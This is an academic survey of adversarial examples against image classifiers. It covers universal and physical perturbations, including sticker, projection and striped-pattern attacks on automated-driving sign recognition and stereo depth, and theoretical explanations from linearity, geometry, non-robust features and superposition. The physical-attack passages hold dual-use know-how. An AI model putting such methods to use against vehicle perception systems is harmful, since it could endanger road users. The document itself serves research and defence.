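A universal perturbation is a single pattern v, within the budget, that changes the network's label for most images when added to them. An attacker can build v by going through a sample of images in turn. Whenever the current v fails to fool the network on an image, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and projects the result back into the budget. After enough passes, v also works on images outside the sample. The attacker computes v once, in advance, and can then add it to new images without gradients or queries.

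The Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so its opening stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew new random stripes for each image, and the stripes did not depend on the picture or on the network's weights.

A single universal perturbation can fool a network on many inputs, and adversarial examples made for one network can fool others. Adversarial examples are therefore not just accidents of one photograph or one training run. Transfer between networks likely occurs because networks trained on similar data come to rely on similar faint patterns. But transfer can be weak, as when repeated sign steps computed on a ResNet-50 fooled the transformer on only 7.5% of images.

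### Perturbations that survive a camera

A perturbation that works on a digital file may fail once someone prints it, because distance, angle, lighting and the camera all alter the pixels. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, is to optimise the average loss over many such alterations:

maximise E[L(t(x + δ), y)]

Here t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. At each step the attacker samples several transformations and averages their gradients, which favours perturbations that work under most conditions over those that work perfectly under one. For a three-dimensional object, the attacker optimises its surface colouring, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint in random light.

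Cameras tend to lose very faint changes, so physical attacks often use a patch, which is a sticker that covers a small area but can have any colours. Road signs are the usual target. A 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, lists attacks that use stickers, projectors, lasers and shadows. Many experiments take place under easy conditions. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, the researchers photographed their altered signs from several distances and angles, but they printed the signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones.

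*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks used patches meant to hide stop signs and speed limits from the cars. They had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

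They traced part of the gap to the cars' memory. Once a commercial system recognises a sign, it retains the sign until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the system might recognise it. If a patch has a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Making a false sign appear requires only one success, so an attack with a 10% chance of working at each of those 20 moments has about an 88% chance of succeeding overall.

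This asymmetry may help explain the much higher success rate in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The attack aimed to make production cars display a wrong sign, such as a 5 km/h limit, and succeeded in 97% of runs on a sunny afternoon. Changing how a car drives can be harder than changing what it displays. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an attack that made a detector miss over 70% of objects but did not affect the complete driving system.

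### Striped patterns and stereo depth

Some physical attacks target systems other than classifiers. In September 2026 the University of Florida announced an attack on depth estimation, which measures how far away things are (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). The attack targets a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from the shift in its position, which is larger for nearer objects.

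Repeated patterns make this matching ambiguous, because one stripe looks like the next. If a shift of 12 pixels corresponds to 10 metres and the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 16 pixels matches equally well but corresponds to 7.5 metres. This is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because no label changes and there is no perturbation budget. An ordinary striped fence can cause the same error.

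The Florida team, working with two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the weakness in all of them. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The team also modified both the conventional algorithms and the AI models to handle repeated patterns. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack is. Repetition alone is not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a plain repeated pattern on a patch 7 metres away produced a distance estimate of 7.1 metres.

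### Do real attackers use these methods?

Laboratory attacks often assume that the attacker has the model's weights or can make thousands of unmonitored queries, and can control the pixels exactly. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out that JPEG compression can erase a faint perturbation, that stronger noise is easier to see, and that a service may detect a series of suspicious queries.

Evidence of malicious use is scarce. In "Real attackers don't compute gradients" (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry could not identify anyone who had used gradients for a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and notes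 that some were attacks on real products by academics who meant no harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cites the 2022 finding for systems that detect network intrusions, and describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the more practical threat. The spammers who added innocent words to their messages used much the same method.

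This evidence comes mostly from computer security rather than image classification, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed. Attacks without gradients are also improving. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) used a language model to suggest ordinary edits to a photograph, such as different weather or a new background, and an image generator to make them. With at most 100 queries per image, this attack fooled each of the eight classifiers in the main comparison more often than four earlier query attacks did. Some of the edit instructions also worked on other images of the same class. The edits are plainly visible and far exceed any normal perturbation budget, but that budget doesn't matter to an attacker who only needs the picture to look natural.

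## Explanations from linearity and high-dimensional geometry

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. They thought the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

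### Many small changes that add up

Most digital images store each value in 8 bits, so changes smaller than one brightness step should not affect a classifier's output. But such changes can add up in a linear score w·x if they all push it in the same direction. If each input value can change by at most ε (an L-infinity budget), the largest possible increase in the score is ε times the L1 norm of the weights, or εmn for n weights of average magnitude m. For fixed ε and m, this increase is proportional to the number of inputs.

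Suppose a linear model scores an image with 3,072 values, every weight has magnitude 0.01, and the attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255. Each change adds only about 0.0003 to the score, but together they add 0.96 if each has the same sign as its weight. With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the L2 norm of the weights, which is 8/255 × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation therefore shifts the score √3072, or about 55, times as much as random noise of the same size.

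This explains why random noise does so little harm and why training on it is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise added. These misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of images altered by a sign step, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Designers make deep networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common nonlinear function, the ReLU, returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others, so a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of image space. The main evidence that this near-linearity contributes to adversarial examples is the success of the single sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a strongly nonlinear model, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the sign-step digits, compared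 with 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier, and its confidence in its mistakes was low. But such networks generalise poorly, and deeper versions were hard to train.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

The shift εmn grows with the number of inputs, but the score it has to overcome may grow too. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as an image gets larger, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the two stays constant. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, using interpolation to enlarge the images. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 and 31 respectively, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in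 both cases. The larger images were therefore no easier to attack, although they had 51 times as many inputs.

This objection shows that high dimension alone does not make a linear classifier fragile, although an aligned perturbation is still about √n times stronger than random noise.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight all the pixels in the right half equally. An attacker must turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. Even when linear models classify handwritten 3s and 7s, the perturbations that fool them are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Perturbations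 for deep networks on photographs look like faint noise, so the linear case does not obviously explain them.

Their alternative starts from the fact that images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. Suppose there are two groups of dots on a sheet of paper, with a wall crossing the paper between them. If the wall is upright, the shortest way from a dot to the wall runs along the paper. If the wall leans until it is almost flat, it still crosses the paper along the same line and separates the dots equally well, but it now lies just above one group and just below the other, so a tiny step off the paper crosses it.

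For a linear classifier, the average distance from the training images to the boundary is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where i and j are the mean images of the two classes, and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining those means. Tanay and Griffin calculated what tilting does to the labels when the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels. If that direction is perpendicular to the line joining the means, the same tilt reduces the average distance from 99% of its maximum to 16%. Accuracy on ordinary images therefore says almost nothing about the tilt.

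*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* attributes the tilting of the boundary to overfitting. It studies weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. A linear score equals ‖w‖ times the distance to the boundary, so ‖w‖ scales the distances that enter the loss. If λ is small, the weights grow, and correctly classified images soon contribute almost nothing to the loss. Training then concentrates on the few misclassified images, which are easy to fit by tilting the boundary. If λ is large, the weights stay small and every image contributes in proportion to its distance, so training pushes the boundary away from the data as a whole. On pairs of handwritten digits, training error was lowest with weak weight decay, distance to the boundary was greatest with strong weight decay, and test error was lowest at an intermediate level.

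The effect also appeared in LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on all ten digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. The perturbations needed to fool the network also became larger and easier for people to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no such benefit with a related penalty on the sum of absolute weights. With a penalty strength of 0.0025, their network had more than 5% training error, and weaker penalties did not help.

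*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* reports that weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. Weight decay controls the gradient of the score with respect to the input only indirectly, through the weights, whereas other methods penalise that gradient directly. The tilting account is also harder to test in a deep network, because the boundary curves and no single angle describes it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt in deep networks too.

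### Random deep networks

Tanay and Griffin's objection depends on the score of a clean image growing in proportion to n. That happens when the weights match a pattern in the image, as they do when the weights are the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. If the signs of the weights are random, the pixels' contributions to the clean score mostly cancel. With 3,072 pixel values of about 0.5 and weights of ±0.01, a typical score is 0.28, and the aligned shift of 0.96 is more than enough to reverse its sign.

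A random weight vector w gives an image x with n values a score of about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n in magnitude, while a perturbation of length r along w changes the score by r‖w‖. A perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√n is therefore enough to change the score's sign. For an image with 150,528 values, that is roughly 0.26% of the image's length. Several theorems extend this calculation to deep networks that have random weights, as they normally do at the start of training, and a single output whose sign is the label.

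*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. It proves that, for most choices of weights and most inputs, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, changes the label. The result holds for any input distribution, so the cause lies in the network. It applies even when another classifier would be robust on the same data, which matters if people can recognise the images without being fooled.

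They also ran a small experiment on networks with two to eight layers, trained to classify digits as odd or even. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√n was 1, and gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original for most of the 1,000 images.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows why a small perturbation can change the sign of a two-layer network's output. For inputs of length √n, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically about 1. With smooth activations, the gradient changes at a rate of at most about 1/√n per unit of distance, so it stays almost constant until the perturbation is about as long as the input. Over shorter distances the network is nearly linear, and a single step of constant length changes the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues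 present this as theoretical support for the linear explanation. For ReLU networks, they note that the attacker could use a direction that does not depend on the input, which gives a universal perturbation.

Later work by Bartlett and colleagues covered deeper networks, and Montanari and Wu removed the restrictions on width. These results were for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but gave no method for finding them.

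In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the label that a random convolutional network gives to an input. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the length of the step is of order ‖x‖/√n, where n is the number of values in the input x. No general result could improve on this order, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of that size.

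The proof combines three facts about the output f, each of which holds with high probability:

1. **Small output.** The output at x is at most a constant a in size, because the random weights of the last layer produce contributions that largely cancel.
2. **Large gradient.** The gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C. Each layer can shrink a typical signal only by a constant factor, and the number of layers is fixed.
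3. **Slowly changing gradient.** Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The distance 2a/C does not grow with the size of the image, whereas the length of the image grows like √n. This argument follows the gradient continuously, but the full proof shows that one straight step also works.

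Most of the technical work goes into showing that the gradient changes slowly. Daniely and Mehalel needed a bound on how much a random convolution can stretch a signal. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so they bounded the stretching at each frequency and then combined the bounds.

The theorem requires that the depth stay constant as the input grows and that the layers not widen too much from one to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for it. The number of channels (values per position) must also grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, even at the input, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at any size.

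The most serious restriction is that the theorems assume random weights. An untrained network cannot recognise anything, so an adversarial example here is only a nearby input with a different output. Training could make the clean score much larger relative to the gradient, as it does for a linear classifier whose weights resemble the digits. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained networks, but only those with two layers. The theorems show that deep networks are fragile before training, but not why ordinary training fails to remove that fragility.

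### Concentration of measure

Other theorems explain adversarial examples by the geometry of the input space and apply to every classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space.

On an ordinary globe of radius 1, adding a strip 0.1 wide to a hemisphere increases its share of the surface from 50% to about 55%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same strip increases it to at least 94.8%, because nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. By the isoperimetric inequality, if any other set covering at least half of the sphere is widened by the same distance, it covers at least as much of the surface as the widened hemisphere. The shape of a classifier's regions therefore cannot prevent this effect.

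Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they were on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved points only along their own sphere found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

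They then proved a limit that holds for any model on this problem. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it to 0.21 requires an error rate of about one in 600,000. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit, so on this problem the only way to become much more robust was to make far fewer errors.

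The limit does not apply to a model with no errors, and one of their networks met this condition. It computed a weighted sum of squares, which suits spheres, and learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples. It could classify the random points correctly because errors in many coefficients can average out.

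Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for an initial error. They treated an image as a point in the cube of all possible pixel values from 0 to 1, and assumed that the classifier gives every point in the cube a label. Consider a class whose label covers at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of that class, where a density of 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image from the class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

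1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct a misprint in the exponent of the original statement.) If U is 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of the class. The formula does not include the number of pixels, n, but the cube's diagonal grows like √n, so the perturbation becomes tiny relative to the diagonal as n increases. The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity budgets.

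The bound depends on U, and a class spread evenly over the cube would consist of pure noise. If each pixel value in a class is limited to half of its possible values, the class occupies only 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, so its density must reach at least 2ⁿ somewhere. For images with n = 3,072 pixel values, the bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, which is nearly half of the cube's diagonal and far above the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

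Shafahi and colleagues recognised this weakness and showed that dimension alone does not set the limit. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that this makes both the image and the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier exactly b times longer in L2, so their ratio stays the same. Ordinary classifiers became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but classifiers trained on adversarial examples followed the theorem, so the extra fragility came from the training.

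They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of input values. The photographs were far more vulnerable, which they attributed to greater variety within each class and therefore a lower U. They concluded that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

### Real images and rising resolution

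People recognise photographs despite small perturbations, so a theorem that ruled out robust classifiers for photographs would have to be wrong about either people or photographs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, examined what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. (They call such classes "concentrated", which invites confusion with concentration of measure.)

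A robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, but in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. Removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 500 dimensions leaves a core with 0.9⁵⁰⁰ of the original volume, or about 10⁻²³. For a class to be classified robustly, almost all of its images must lie in such a core.

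Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are both localised and well separated, meaning that their regions overlap little even after each is widened by 2ε. This classifier gives a class's label to every point within ε of that class's region. Localisation alone is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region.

They illustrated this on a high-dimensional sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point, its members' distances from that point are evenly distributed, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class has no upper limit at the chosen point, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat boundary around the first class is robust because a perturbation of 0.01 can carry only about a tenth of its members across. The general theorem proves that a robust classifier exists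 but gives no way to find one.

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures classed by the program that made them. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images varied most, and calculated how quickly its volume shrank as the number of input values n grew. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means stronger localisation.

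For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, and the other two collections showed the same trend. With λ = 0.80, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee until the typical change per value reaches about half of the brightness range. Successful attacks need only a small fraction of that, so the theorem, though true, is irrelevant for these images. The estimates of λ may be somewhat too high, because the method needed at least 30,000 images per class and most of these were altered copies of a much smaller set of originals, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

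Localisation did not make these images safer as resolution rose, so it is not enough to protect a classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the three collections, with and without defences, at four resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the perturbation needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per value fell between the lowest and highest resolutions by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures.

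The total length of the perturbation changed differently, because the number of values rose by a factor of 39. The table converts the results for the most robust networks into a typical change per value (in brightness steps out of 255) and an L2 length.

| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
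| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Enlarging a picture and its perturbation together from 64 to 400 pixels a side would make the perturbation 6.25 times longer in L2. The measured perturbations became only 1.3 to 2.7 times longer, so attacks became easier relative to the picture but not in absolute L2 length. For some undefended networks, even the absolute length shrank. On the generated pictures, for example, the length needed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from about 0.29 to 0.16.

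These results are compatible with the earlier ones on enlarged digits, because duplicating or interpolating pixels adds no new information, whereas a photograph at a higher resolution contains fine detail that a network can learn to use. The effect was strongest for the generated pictures, where the classes may differ only in subtle traces left by each program. The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole cause, because the trend also appeared in classifiers built on CLIP, which resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it.

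Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether adversarial examples are caused by the distribution of real images in high-dimensional space or by the architecture of the networks. Their measurements show that the images of a class fill a minute part of the cube of possible images, while a classifier has to divide the whole cube among its labels. The region a network assigns to a class can therefore be vastly larger than the set of images it is meant to contain, and have a much higher dimension.

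## Explanations from what networks learn

Geometric arguments describe where a decision boundary can lie, but its actual position depends on training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, that people do not notice, and that a small perturbation can reverse. Because training rewards only accuracy, a network uses these patterns as readily as it uses ears or tails. An attacker can therefore change the network's prediction by altering the patterns while leaving the ears and tails intact.

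### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image.
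- It is useful but non-robust if the average is positive on clean images and the attacker can make it negative.

Suppose each image gives two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After scaling, both have a correlation of 0.71 with the label, so they are equally useful. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 lowers the first correlation only to 0.57, but reverses the second to −0.71.

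If both measurements follow normal distributions, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance. The second measurement therefore gets ten times the weight of the first, and shifting it by 0.2 is enough to cancel a typical score. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for problems of this kind, adversarial training, which trains on perturbations chosen to raise the loss, acts as if the data varied more in such fragile directions and so reduces their weight.

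### Learning from images that look mislabelled

These definitions do not show that real photographs contain useful non-robust features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbations pointed to the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong label t for each training image. In one version t is random. In the other it is the next label on the list, so every bird becomes a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
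3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network classifies it as t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t. To a person, it still shows a bird, with the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals, using a budget of 3. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

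| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because the visible content of the training pictures is misleading there. A network that had learned from shapes would call every test cat a "deer". A network that labels cats correctly must use something it learned from pictures of birds labelled "cat", and only the perturbation in those pictures is related to cats.

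Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. They then gave the altered image the original's label. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% robust accuracy, and training on images built the same way from a non-robust network gave 0.8%. Changing the training data alone can therefore make a network considerably more robust, though robust accuracy stayed below the adversarially trained network's 82.5%.

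### Why perturbations transfer

Non-robust features would explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained separately are likely to learn the same predictive patterns. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point by analogy, noting that programmers working separately and hastily are unlikely to produce the same bug.

The explanation also predicts that architectures that learn more from the perturbations made for a given network should be fooled by them more often. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-label images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test images.

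### Leakage and counterexamples

The journal *Distill* published several comments on this work, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations had also carried some robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, but each attack moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label, creating a small correlation that a new network could learn from.

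Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images, using ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3% in the table. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the figure for the ImageNet animals. On the next-label images, the same method gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features there point to the wrong class. The objection therefore does not apply to the next-label result.

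Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He attacked one ResNet18 while requiring ten others, trained from different random starts, to keep giving the correct label. At each step the attacker lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the wrong label and y is the right one. The second term penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled its own target on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD (99.6%). But its perturbations produced the chosen label on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

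Nakkiran then repeated the next-label experiment with these images. The new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9% the next label on the list, because it had learned from the visible content of its training images. With PGD images, the same experiment gave 23.7% correct labels and 40.4% next labels, so the network used non-robust features but relied more on the visible ones.

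Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran generated all-black (−1) or all-white (+1) images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them wrong labels. A linear classifier can solve this problem and resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

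In a reply printed with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and his co-authors wrote that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that fixing the other causes would not remove the vulnerability that useful features create. They also observed that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their account of transfer.

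Whether these features are a defect or a discovery is partly a philosophical question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people tried to guess the labels that computers had given to adversarial images. They did better than chance on most images, so human vision may pick up some of the same patterns. The paper treats non-robust features as real regularities that people miss, perhaps because human eyes are less sensitive to fine detail spread across an image. Given Nakkiran's images, that conclusion applies only to perturbations that transfer.

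### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works well when few features are present in any one input, because they then interfere little with each other and a threshold in each unit can suppress the interference.

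An attacker can overcome the threshold by activating many features slightly. Suppose 20 units store 100 features of equal strength, spread as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps of one feature with all 100, including itself, then add up to 100/20 = 5. Ignoring the thresholds, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change that feature's apparent strength by up to √5 × ε, or about 2.2ε, compared with ε if all the directions were perpendicular. With an L-infinity budget of ε, the change can approach 21ε.

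Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks do not classify inputs, so the attacker tried to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, using a perturbation one tenth as long as an average input.

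Gorton and Lewis first changed the amount of superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 networks, varying the probability that a feature was present from 1 down to 0.1. Rarer features led to more superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable to attack. However, vulnerability temporarily dropped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis then intervened in the other direction, training new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps must matter as well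 as their number.

Superposition is harder to measure in a real network because nobody has a list of its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a larger set of learned features, with only a few active at a time. They studied ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images (351 against 126), while images altered by a single sign step activated hardly more than clean ones.

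Less superposition in robust networks would explain the better reconstruction, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no other cause. However, the activations of robust networks could also vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. A larger limitation, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network. They could therefore only change robustness in ResNet18 and observe a proxy for superposition, rather than test how changing superposition affects robustness. The toy networks show that superposition can cause vulnerability, but not how much of an image classifier's vulnerability it causes.

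### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues examined the region of image space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from images of uniform random noise and following the gradient that raised the class's probability until it passed 90%.

They measured the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

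Here the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images.

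CLIP had the same mismatch at full resolution, with a ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528. The result was much the same when the text prompt was a string of random letters instead of "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the space that every image lies close to it. They modelled the region as an ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a cube with D dimensions, placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

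(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

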